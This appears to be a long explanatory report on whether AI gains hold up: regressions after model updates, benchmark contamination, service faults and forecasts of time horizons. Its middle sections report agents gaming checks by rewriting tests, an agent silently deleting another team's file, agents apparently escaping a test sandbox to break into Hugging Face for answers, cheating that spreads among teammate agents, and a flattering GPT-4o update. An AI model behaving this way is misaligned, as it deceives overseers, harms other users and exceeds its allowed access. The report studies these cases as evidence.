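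The results also depended on the prompt. With a second prompt, which has the model work through a list of questions before grading, GPT-5 Mini matched more human grades than its predecessor, and negative flips fell from 28.0% to 11.5%. Qwen 3 did far worse than Qwen 2.5 with this prompt, matching 15% of human grades on one set of queries, compared with 48% for Qwen 2.5. The next version, Qwen 3.5, matched 56%, so a firm that upgraded directly from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.5 would not have seen this drop.

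The Gemini Flash models give the most encouraging result. The share of passages lost fell from 4.8% between versions 2.5 and 3.5 to 2.3% between 3.7 and 3.8. But Google released versions 3.5 to 3.8 within a few months of one another, so the later updates may have changed the models less. Average scores with the direct prompt had also stopped improving by then.

Some of the remaining 2.3% may be noise. Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini models three times and found that average scores hardly changed. But individual answers can vary a lot even when the average is stable, as GPT-4 Turbo's geometry results show.

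### Why do updates break things that worked?

Training a model to be better at one thing can make it worse at another. Cacioli found that Llama 3.1 got worse at physics but better at law, economics and psychology, whereas Qwen 3 got worse at law but better at the other three. Noise alone would be unlikely to concentrate the losses in one subject. An older model can also do better than a newer one because it is more specialised. In *SWE-Chain* (2026), a test in which coding agents upgrade software packages through a series of releases, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly better than the newer, more general GPT-5.4.

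An update can also change how a model handles requirements that the prompt leaves out. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 20 requirements for each of three jobs, such as giving travel advice, and wrote prompts that stated only ten of them. They then compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3. In 22.9% of cases, the new version met a requirement less often than the old one.

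That figure includes drops of as little as one percentage point, at most two of the 200 examples for each job, so part of it is surely noise. The large drops are more informative. When the prompt left a requirement out, the success rate fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice as often as when the prompt stated it. After one small update, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to write skimmable answers. A developer who had never asked for them, because the model always gave them, would have had no reason to look for this change.

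A newer model can do worse than an older one when prompts and software fit the older model too closely. *AgentSPEX* (2026) reports results for two coding agents on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. When the agents switched from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, mini-SWE-agent's success rate fell from 76.8% to 75.6% and Live-SWE-agent's fell from 78.0% to 71.2%, although METR had measured a much longer time horizon for Opus 4.6.

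The first drop is only six problems and could easily be chance. The second, for Live-SWE-agent, is 34 problems, which noise is unlikely to explain. Even if repeating the test changed the result on a hundred problems, gains and losses would mostly cancel, leaving a typical net change of about ten. *AgentSPEX* blames agents that mix their prompts into the program code, where a small change in the model's behaviour may require changes to both. The paper proposes another way to build agents, so its authors have an interest in this diagnosis, but the diagnosis would explain how a stronger model could produce a weaker agent.

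An AI system's performance can change even when its model stays the same. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) kept one Qwen model fixed while testing 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, the software that lets the model read files and run commands. It ran each release twice on 50 problems from SWE-Bench Verified, so any change larger than the noise must come from the software. But with only 100 attempts per release, a difference of a few percentage points between two releases is weak evidence of a real change.

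### How well do the remedies work?

A firm can avoid regressions by staying with a fixed version of a model, if its maker offers one. But it also misses the improvements, and the protection lasts only until the maker withdraws that version. When Ma and colleagues wrote their paper, four of the five models they had tested already had a retirement date. Going back to an older version to save money is also risky. A user who switched from Llama 3.1 back to Llama 3 for relevance grading would lose the correct grades that the update had gained on 21.8% of passages.

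Most firms will have to change models eventually, so they need *regression tests*, which software developers use to check that a new version hasn't broken anything that worked. Ordinary software fails such a test if a single case goes wrong. Ma and colleagues argue that this standard makes no sense for language models, because so many individual answers change with every update. They recommend testing groups of similar cases and recording which prompt was used with which model. In the discussions they used from the software site GitHub, 90% of the regressions concerned toxic posts, a pattern that an overall accuracy score would have hidden.

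A group of similar tasks has to be fairly large to show whether a newer model has lost an ability. If the old model succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks, with the same chance of success on each, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about four tasks. A fall to 85 could therefore be noise, but a fall to 75 almost certainly isn't. Running the old model twice shows how much noise to expect. Repeating each task also helps, and Cacioli estimates that three runs are enough to measure a task's success rate quite reliably.

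Regression tests only catch failures that somebody thought to test for, and unstated requirements are easy to overlook. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy could drop by 19% as they added more requirements to the prompt. Models already met 41.1% of the unstated ones almost every time. It worked better to have a program choose which requirements to state and leave out those the model met anyway. Improving prompts with these requirements in mind raised accuracy by a modest 4.8% on average. The choice of requirements would need checking again after the next update, because the model may then meet different ones by default.

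Developers can also train a new model to agree with the old one. In MUSCLE, Echterhoff and colleagues add a small set of trainable parameters to the new model for each task. When the model being trained predicts the next piece of text wrongly, the method pulls its prediction towards the old model's, and otherwise towards that of a version of the new model trained for the task in the usual way. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1 on a test of language understanding, MUSCLE reduced the negative flip rate from 10.3% to 6.1%. Accuracy also rose from 73% to 80%, and fewer mistakes mean fewer negative flips, so only part of the reduction comes from closer agreement with the old model.

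The method worked best when the old and new models had similar scores. For updates with a large jump in ability, it usually removed only 1% to 5% of the negative flips on multiple-choice tests, and in one case the number of flips increased slightly. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, so a firm that rents a closed model over the internet can't use it.

A firm with access to both versions could instead send each task to whichever is more likely to get it right. In the example of 1,000 tasks, the new model does 850 and the old one can do another 60, so a firm that always chose correctly would get 910 done and would lose no tasks when a model was updated. Sheng and Lu tried a simple version of this, sending the 10% of requests that seemed most at risk back to the old model. Across the three updates they report, accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one, stayed the same in another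 and fell by 0.3 points in the third. Even these figures may be optimistic, because Sheng and Lu chose which signs of risk to use after seeing the results.

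## Do the gains hold up on fresh tests and in daily use?

AI often scores lower on fresh tests than on old public ones, and a service can get worse even when the model behind it stays the same. Some employers have also taken work back from AI. That is weak evidence that the AI lost an ability, because employers can make the same decision because of cost, customers or employment law.

### Leaked questions

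Companies train language models on text from the internet, which includes many tests and their answers. A model trained on a test question may recall the answer instead of working it out, a problem researchers call *contamination*.

Suppose a model can solve half of all problems of a certain kind. If a fifth of the questions on a test have leaked and the model remembers all of those answers, it scores 60% (20% from memory, plus half of the other 80%). If two fifths have leaked by the time the company trains a successor, the successor scores 70% without being any more able. Public test questions have more time to leak before each new generation of models, so scores can easily rise even if the models are no more able.

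Coding tests are especially at risk of having their answers end up in a model's training data. The 500 problems in SWE-Bench Verified are bugs that programmers fixed long ago, and the fixes are public. In 2025 Microsoft researchers built SWE-bench-Live from more recent problems and planned to keep updating it. They ran a coding agent, OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on both tests, and it solved 43% of the older problems and 19% of the newer ones.

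Leaks probably don't explain the whole gap. Human reviewers removed unclear and unfair problems from SWE-Bench Verified, whereas the newer test was put together largely by software, so its problems may be harder. The newer test also covers many more projects, but that seems to matter less, because the agent solved only about 23% of the newer problems even in projects the old test had used.

A model trained before either test existed can help separate leaks from difficulty. With invented scores:

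| | Old test | Fresh test |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, trained before both tests | 40% | 30% |
| Newer model, trained after the old test came out | 60% | 38% |

The older model can't have been trained on either test, so its ten-point drop suggests that the fresh questions are harder. The newer model drops by 22 points, and leaks may account for the extra 12. It still scores higher than the older model, but by 8 points instead of 20.

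An agent with internet access can also look up the answer during the test. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information it wouldn't have in the situation the test is meant to imitate. For example, an agent working on a bug from 2022 may be able to download the fix that was released later, which a programmer with a new bug couldn't do. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports an extreme case from July 2026, in which a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

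### Passing the check without doing the work

An agent that has to make a program pass its tests can fix the program or rewrite the tests. Rewriting the tests is an example of *reward hacking*, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. If an agent passes the checks on 70 of 100 tasks but cheats on 20 of those, it has completed only 50 as intended.

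Finding the 20 is difficult because both human reviewers and AI judges miss things. Efroni plants a known loophole in each task so that software can record whether the agent used it. This reliably detects use of the planted loopholes but misses any loopholes the researchers didn't think of. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has an AI monitor read the full record of each run. The institute treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating.

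Models differ enormously in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. These are some of the results, with the figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash from InternetUA:

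| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan runs each scenario variant five times, for at least 125 runs per model. Chance could easily explain the gap between 0.8% and 1.1%, but not the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

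We can't correct a model's score on another test by subtracting the cheating rate Gray Swan measured, because Gray Swan chose scenarios to reveal cheating and other tests may offer fewer opportunities. Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers more than fooling a scorer. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The space was free afterwards, so a simple check would have passed the work.

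The results make some measures of progress more trustworthy than others. People review results for METR's time horizons and for the Remote Labor Index, which makes cheating easier to notice. A leaderboard that uses only automatic checks might rank a model that cheats in half its runs above one that cheats less and does more of the work.

Testing agents one at a time may understate how much they cheat in daily use, where they often share files and messages. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that saw a teammate cheat and get the work accepted, 94% cheated too, although they rarely cheated when working alone. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

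The habit also carried over to a new problem, where agents had no teammates' work to copy. Of the agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. Even 32% is high. The instructions may be part of the reason, since Vaid found a similar rate, 33%, when agents started from an empty record and knew that any work passing the visible tests would count. A firm that judges its agents only by visible tests gives them much the same incentive.

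### How amateurs beat superhuman Go programs

A test score untainted by leaks or cheating can still mislead if the test leaves out situations that people can create on purpose. KataGo, a program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human. By early 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues had trained another program solely to beat it. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though ordinary amateurs could beat the new program.

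The attack led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late, although a human player of moderate strength would have seen it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the researchers, learned the attack and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play.

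Later defences stopped the original attack but not new versions of it. In 2024 researchers tried three:

- training KataGo on positions from the attack;
- repeated rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the program trained against them;
- a program built on a different kind of neural network.

They then trained a new attacker against each. The attackers won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games respectively, mostly with variations on the same ring.

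KataGo remained strong against ordinary opponents, but its weakness matters for jobs in which someone gains from the AI's mistakes. An AI that approves insurance claims might be right on 99% of last year's claims, but once a fraudster finds a kind of false claim that it always approves, more of those claims will be submitted. Summarizing a deposition carries less of this risk, because the witness usually doesn't know how the AI will read the transcript.

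### Can a service get worse while the model stays the same?

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that doesn't degrade with use. But most people use a model through a company's servers, and the company can change its settings and hidden instructions at any time.

In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described faults that had made Claude's answers worse for some users over the previous weeks. From 5 August, the company's systems sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents. A routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers then raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

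Two more faults appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other came from a shortcut for finding the most probable next words, which sometimes discarded the most probable one.

About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even a low fault rate can affect that many people, because each person sends many messages. If 0.8% of messages were misrouted independently, someone who sent 44 messages would have a 30% chance of being affected. But the errors clustered, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed none.

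Anthropic's own tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its scores hardly changed. The tests were also noisy, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic said that the faults alone caused the decline and that it never lowers quality because of high demand.

A similar episode followed in spring 2026, this time in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

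| Date | Change | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Claude Code reasoned less by default, to save time | Anthropic reversed it on 7 April |
| 26 March | A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour | Anthropic fixed it on 10 April |
| 16 April | New instructions told Claude to keep its messages short | Anthropic reversed it on 20 April |

Companies that connected their own software directly to Claude were unaffected. But in Claude Code, the bug made Claude forgetful and repetitive, because Claude kept working without a record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Fortune (2026) reported that some users cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

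The length limit had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the problem only when it removed the instructions line by line and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. A firm with few regression tests would probably have missed a loss of that size too.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began reversing it three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have favoured agreeable answers.

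The update had done well in OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it early liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. None of its release tests measured flattery. Flattery is a harder problem than a faulty server because it was part of the reason users approved of the update, and OpenAI took their approval as evidence of quality.

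Such problems have continued. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI told customers that it was investigating a fault with its model GPT-6.1 Sol, but did not give a cause (*6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance*, 2026). In the cases the two companies have explained, the decline was temporary, lasting from a few days to about six weeks. But a firm that had already let its staff go would have had nobody to do the work in the meantime.

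### Retired models and open weights

A company can also withdraw a model permanently. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days after an outcry, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This preserves the models' abilities but doesn't oblige Anthropic to let customers use them.

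AI companies can now replace a model before a cautious employer finishes testing it. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) reports that the new model scored 4 points higher on a combined index of benchmarks and cost 31% less per task. But a firm that takes two weeks to approve a model would still have been testing GPT-6 Sol when GPT-6.1 Sol arrived.

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable computers can then keep a copy. Because no company can take back the copies, the AI available to people cannot become less capable than these open models. If every commercial service closed tomorrow, a law firm with an open model on its own machines could go on using it to summarise depositions.

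The floor has drawbacks. The firm has to pay for the computers and maintain the software, and it gets no improvements unless it switches models. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst for cheating in Gray Swan's test, according to InternetUA. A developer also can't recall a faulty open model. Marketing AI Institute quotes its founder, Paul Roetzer, as saying that OpenAI could reverse the GPT-4o update for everybody within about a day, which would have been impossible if people had downloaded the weights.

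### When the work changes

A model can also become outdated because the work keeps changing after its training ends. Suppose a paralegal's AI can state all of a court's filing rules correctly when its training ends, and the court then changes 2% of them each month. After six months the AI would state about 89% of the rules correctly, and after a year about 78%.

An ordinary benchmark would not reveal this decline, because its answers are as old as its questions. The AI would still score 100% on last year's test of filing rules, including those the court has since abolished. To detect the problem, the firm needs new questions with current answers.

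The usual remedy is to give the AI the current rules along with each task, or let it search for them. That works well if the firm knows which rules matter and keeps its copies up to date, though this upkeep is a new task for someone. It works less well for unwritten knowledge, such as how a newly appointed judge likes to receive documents.

### Why do employers take work back from AI?

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that this had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

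Klarna kept using the assistant after this change of course, which many reports treated as a failure of AI. Later in 2025 the company estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before the change. It apparently kept AI on routine questions and hired people for customers who needed or wanted them. These are Klarna's own figures and depend on how it converts conversations into jobs, but they don't suggest that the AI lost any ability.

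Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed itself more completely. In July 2025 it announced 45 job cuts in customer service and said a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phone. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant, and let the workers stay.

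The bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week had already given reason for doubt. Divided among 45 jobs, it comes to about nine calls a day each, which seems very few for a full-time call centre worker. The bank probably overestimated how much of the work the bot had taken over, and here too there is no sign that the bot got worse.

Australian law affected how that mistake came to light. A redundancy there is genuine only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job, so a union can challenge the claim that AI has replaced a worker. In a country without such a rule, the bank might have cut the jobs and accepted longer queues, and observers would have counted the same bot as a success.

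An employer can also change its mind about using an AI because of costs, even if the AI's success rate stays the same. If a firm learns that failed calls are driving customers away, the success rate the AI needs to break even rises, and an AI that seemed worth using may no longer be worth it.

To show that an AI had lost an ability, the employer would have to compare the AI's earlier and later results on similar calls, judged by the same standard. Neither Klarna nor the bank has published such a comparison.

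### Fewer call centre jobs, but more in the Philippines

The total number of call centre jobs has been falling, even though individual reversals attract attention. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, puts worldwide employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show lower employment than a year earlier.

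The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but that doesn't prove chatbots caused it. Revelio Labs has a more useful comparison for middle-income countries, where call centre jobs grew in step with other office jobs until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or fell while the others kept growing. A general slump in office work can't explain that difference. The cause must be particular to call centres, and AI is the obvious candidate, though companies may also have moved customers to apps and websites that need no AI.

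Even if AI caused the whole decline, about 2% a year is slow for a job that many people expected to vanish. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that customer support jobs would be "totally gone" (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*).

The industry is still growing in the Philippines. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* reports that employment nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million. That is average growth of 7% to 8% a year.

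AI may even be helping the Philippines while it reduces jobs elsewhere. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that firms can trade labour across borders more easily when language is less of an obstacle. If AI helps a worker in Manila serve customers who previously needed a worker in Ohio, the job moves abroad without AI taking it over.

Making a service cheaper or easier to use can also increase demand for it. Suppose a call centre's staff used to answer 100 calls, and AI now handles 40% of all calls. If customers make 150 calls because getting through has become easier, staff still answer 90. If customers make 200, staff answer 120, and the call centre has to hire even though AI now handles the other 80.

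## Is progress steady enough to forecast from?

METR's time horizons have grown steadily enough to forecast a year ahead to within a factor of two or three. Beyond a year, the same data are consistent with very different outcomes. Forecasts of when AI will do particular kinds of work have been less accurate, and some were off by more than twenty years.

### Are the doubling times getting shorter?

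In March 2025, METR reported that horizons on its software tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it published the trend on the old and new tasks side by side:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

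The new tasks explain only part of the apparent acceleration. On the old tasks alone, the horizon's doubling time drops from 196 days to 109 if we count only models released since 2024. Switching to the new tasks shortens it further, to 89 days. Over a year, the horizon would grow 3.6-fold at the 196-day rate and 17-fold at the 89-day rate.

The 89-day figure is tentative because it depends on fewer than eleven leading models. Anyone who picks the starting year after seeing the chart can also mistake a lucky run for acceleration. METR also thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two columns aren't quite comparable.

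Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans are an unlikely explanation, since ErnestScribbler found that correcting for them changed doubling times by less than 10%. The change of tasks shifted the doubling time for models since 2023 by about 20%.

Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for AI. This could also have made progress look faster, but only between 2023 and early 2025, when leading models crossed it. Horizons kept growing quickly afterwards, so progress on this kind of software task probably did speed up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours a year later, a doubling every 3.3 months. Even if the true horizon for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time was five months.

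METR's figure from November 2026, on another new set of tasks, is about 3.6 months (110 days). It falls between January's two figures of 131 and 89 days, so it could suggest either acceleration or a slowdown, depending on which one it is compared with. It is weak evidence for either because the tasks are different and most of the human times are estimates.

METR's 2025 comparison of nine other benchmarks found doubling times from 2.5 to 17 months, with a median near four. Over a year, the horizon would grow 28-fold on the fastest benchmark and 1.6-fold on the slowest, so a software trend is a poor basis for forecasting other work. According to a comment on Transformer, an AI news site, even the agreement between benchmarks proves little, because many of the human times on the other tests are guesses too, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train their models for all of them.

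Records of everyday work avoid some of these problems. Naam reports that the 80% horizon for tasks inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. But four months is a short period, and staff may give better models harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement.

### One past, several futures

*How to game the METR plot* suggests that METR's method almost guarantees a steady trend. Once METR assumes a logistic curve, each additional task a new model solves will almost certainly continue the straight line, and METR mostly tests models it expects to set records. A commenter replied that many other curves produce the same exponential trend.

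METR's curve also takes no account of release dates, which weakens the objection. For this reason, Nguyen and Fithian accept the exponential growth as an observation, though they criticise other parts of the method. The curve can affect how far apart two models appear on the chart, but not whether companies release them at regular intervals.

A steady record doesn't determine how progress will continue. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four statistical models to METR's results. The models matched past results about equally well but produced very different forecasts.

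A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose an AI has a horizon of 40 hours today and the next doubling will take four months. After that, each doubling could take slightly more time than the one before, the same time, or slightly less:

| Each doubling takes | Horizon a year ago | Horizon in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 3 hours | 7 months of work |
| The same time | 5 hours | 15 months of work |
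| 10% less than the last | 7 hours | 8 years of work |

All three values for a year ago fall within METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, which runs from just under 3 hours to 12 hours. That measurement is too imprecise to show which path AI is on, even though the forecasts differ by a factor of more than ten.

Even a correct forecast of an eight-year horizon might mean less than it seems. Cotra points out that very long projects usually consist of shorter pieces, and that a team can easily divide up a month of work on an online shop. If the same is true for AI, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would work fully, because dividing up a six-month project well enough could take two months. But her argument is some reason to think that the step from two-week tasks to year-long ones could be much smaller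 in practice than it looks on the chart.

### How did earlier forecasts turn out?

In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest at the time was about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, but Cotra raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up. Cotra gave an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40 hours.

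The forecast looked too low within weeks. Opus 4.6 came out in February with a horizon of about 12 hours, and solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours in at least some attempts. In March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

By November, the best models had reached a time horizon of about one working week, or 40 hours. Taken at face value, that is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below the March guess. The January median was too low by less than a factor of two, which is respectable for a forecast eleven months ahead. But nobody can score the March guess properly, because it was about tasks like those in METR's old suite, which could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

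Forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and when, go back further. AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016) lists 32 tasks from that year's Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which asked machine-learning researchers when AI would manage each one. The dates for several have now come, and AI has done one task long before its date:

| Task | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | AI could do it by 2022 |
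| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 2026 | AI could do it by 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | AI could do it by 2026 |
| Handle phone banking as well as human operators | 2024 | Doubtful |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not yet |

Phone banking is hard to score because the survey's wording requires the AI to annoy customers no more than people do. Commonwealth Bank's experience with its voice bot in 2025 suggests that AI had not clearly met that standard by the forecast date. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects robots to do tasks like laundry at roughly human speed by 2027.

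The researchers expected robots to fold laundry 28 years before AI matched the best Putnam students, but AI matched the students first. Speeding up or slowing down all of their forecasts would not have corrected the order.

Researchers in the survey also gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, but they expected it to take about 120 years to reach the same chance that every job would be automated. This is strange because jobs are made of tasks, so an AI that can do every task should also be able to do every job.

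Different respondents answered the two questions, and the wording probably explains much of the gap. Before answering, those asked about jobs had to consider particular occupations, such as surgeon and AI researcher, which brings hard cases to mind. "Every task" is more abstract, and people can easily picture only the kind of task that AI is already learning. Some may also have considered whether society would accept machines in every job, although the question asked only whether machines could do the work.

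The gap remained in the latest survey, from 2023, whose 2,778 respondents gave 2047 for every task and 2116 for every job. A year earlier, the answers were 2060 and 2164. Estimates that shift by 13 and 48 years after one year of news are a better measure of how impressed researchers are at the moment than of when either event will happen.

### The last few per cent

Mertens and colleagues at MIT used their ratings of written work to project that in 2030 the best models will do minimally sufficient work on 88% to 97% of the text tasks in their data, depending on task length. For work better than an average employee's, the projected range is 78% to 91%.

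They assume that progress continues at its 2024 and 2025 pace, and they call the result an upper bound because computing power, hardware and algorithms may all improve more slowly. Because of the screening, the result is also not a forecast that AI will do nine tenths of human work.

At such high success rates, the answer depends heavily on the curve. Take tasks of about 90 minutes, on which the best models succeeded about 70% of the time in the third quarter of 2025, with a gain of eight or nine percentage points a year. Here are three ways the gain could continue, with the time AI would need to reach each success rate:

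| Assumption | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of success rise by 0.411 a year, as in the MIT data | 3.3 years | 5.1 years | 9.1 years |
| The failure rate halves every 2.5 years | 4.0 years | 6.5 years | 12.3 years |
| Log-odds rise steadily on 95% of tasks, and AI always fails the rest | 4.0 years | Never | Never |

The three assumptions lead to nearly the same answer for 90%, but for 99% the answers range from nine years to never. The third assumption is plausible, since a few faulty prompts or overly strict raters would be enough to make it true.

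In the pricing example, the firm could stop checking the AI's work once the AI succeeded 97% of the time. Depending on the assumption, that would happen in about six years, in about eight, or never. The MIT data can't show which assumption is right, because the AI success rates in them are still far below 97%.

### Does "faster" mean anything?

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody can say whether AI is accelerating, because AI capability has no scale with equal units. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming wherever it starts, but we can't conclude that a pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is 50% better at maths than one who gets 4. Test scores can show which of two models is better, but not by how much.

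Lewis's main example compares two popular charts that are supposed to summarise the same progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises roughly in a straight line, while METR's time horizons curve steeply upwards. If each extra hour of horizon were an equal gain in capability, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 (from about 5 hours to 12) would be larger than all earlier AI progress combined. Almost nobody believes that, but the alternative view that each doubling is an equal gain is also an assumption.

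The Epoch index doesn't have equal units either. It converts benchmark scores into ability with a logistic curve, so a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other curves may fit the scores equally well but give different intervals between ability levels. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem alone. A bigger problem is that researchers design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If the kind of benchmark changed around 2024, the index and METR's horizons could both show an acceleration caused by that change.

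One reply is that minutes are equal units. "The horizon doubled in four months instead of seven" is a clear statement about which tasks a model completes, whatever it implies about capability in general. An employer can likewise measure hours saved or the share of summaries a lawyer accepts, and can say that either is rising faster without a theory of intelligence.

The date when AI first does a certain task also stays the same whether the chart shows hours, logarithms or index points.

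But the objection still applies to extrapolation. Suppose a horizon grows from 1 hour to 4 and then to 16 in successive years. Someone who expects another fourfold rise will predict 64 hours next year, while someone who expects another 12-hour rise will predict 28, so the forecast depends on the choice of scale. Growth by a constant multiple has fit past results on METR's tasks better than growth by a constant amount, but those tasks cover one kind of work, and the pattern may not hold for others.

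The same applies to METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, since it comes from a version of the Epoch index. Index scores are climbing faster, but concluding that capability is growing twice as fast requires assuming that a point on the index represents the same improvement now as it did two years ago.

### Trends or the difficulty of tasks?

Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extending trends is a good way to forecast progress on tasks AI can already do to some extent, and a bad way for tasks it can't do at all. A 2016 table of important AI abilities by the computer scientist Andrew Ng did not include programming, mathematics, answering questions or generating images. Anyone who extended the trends of 2016 would have predicted improvements in the abilities the table listed.

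Erdil thinks the economist Daron Acemoglu made this mistake in 2024, when he estimated that AI would add only about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu started from the 20% of tasks, by wages, that language models could affect, and assumed that automation would be worth its cost on 23% of those. That leaves 4.6% of tasks, with modest savings on each. Erdil accepts the result as an estimate for better versions of existing language models, but not for ten years of AI progress.

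The alternative is to ask how hard a task is in itself. The human brain shows that a system with its resources can do the work, and by Erdil's estimates, AI developers already have enough computing power and, for most tasks, enough data. They lack algorithms as good as the brain's. Evolution took at most 10⁴⁵ calculations to produce the brain's algorithms, while AI developers had used perhaps 10³⁰ by 2025.

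Erdil assumed that the amount needed was equally likely to fall anywhere between those powers of ten. If total computing grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of the fifteen steps, which gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halved this to allow for errors in the reasoning, then said the real chance was significantly higher than 10%, because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more computing power.

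The 20% figure depends almost entirely on the limits, and would be 30% with an upper limit of 10⁴⁰. The argument is more useful for predicting which tasks AI will master first. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine how animals see and move, but very little time to refine scientific reasoning, so people's algorithms for science are probably easier to beat. Mathematics did come before laundry, although the experts in 2016 had predicted the opposite order.

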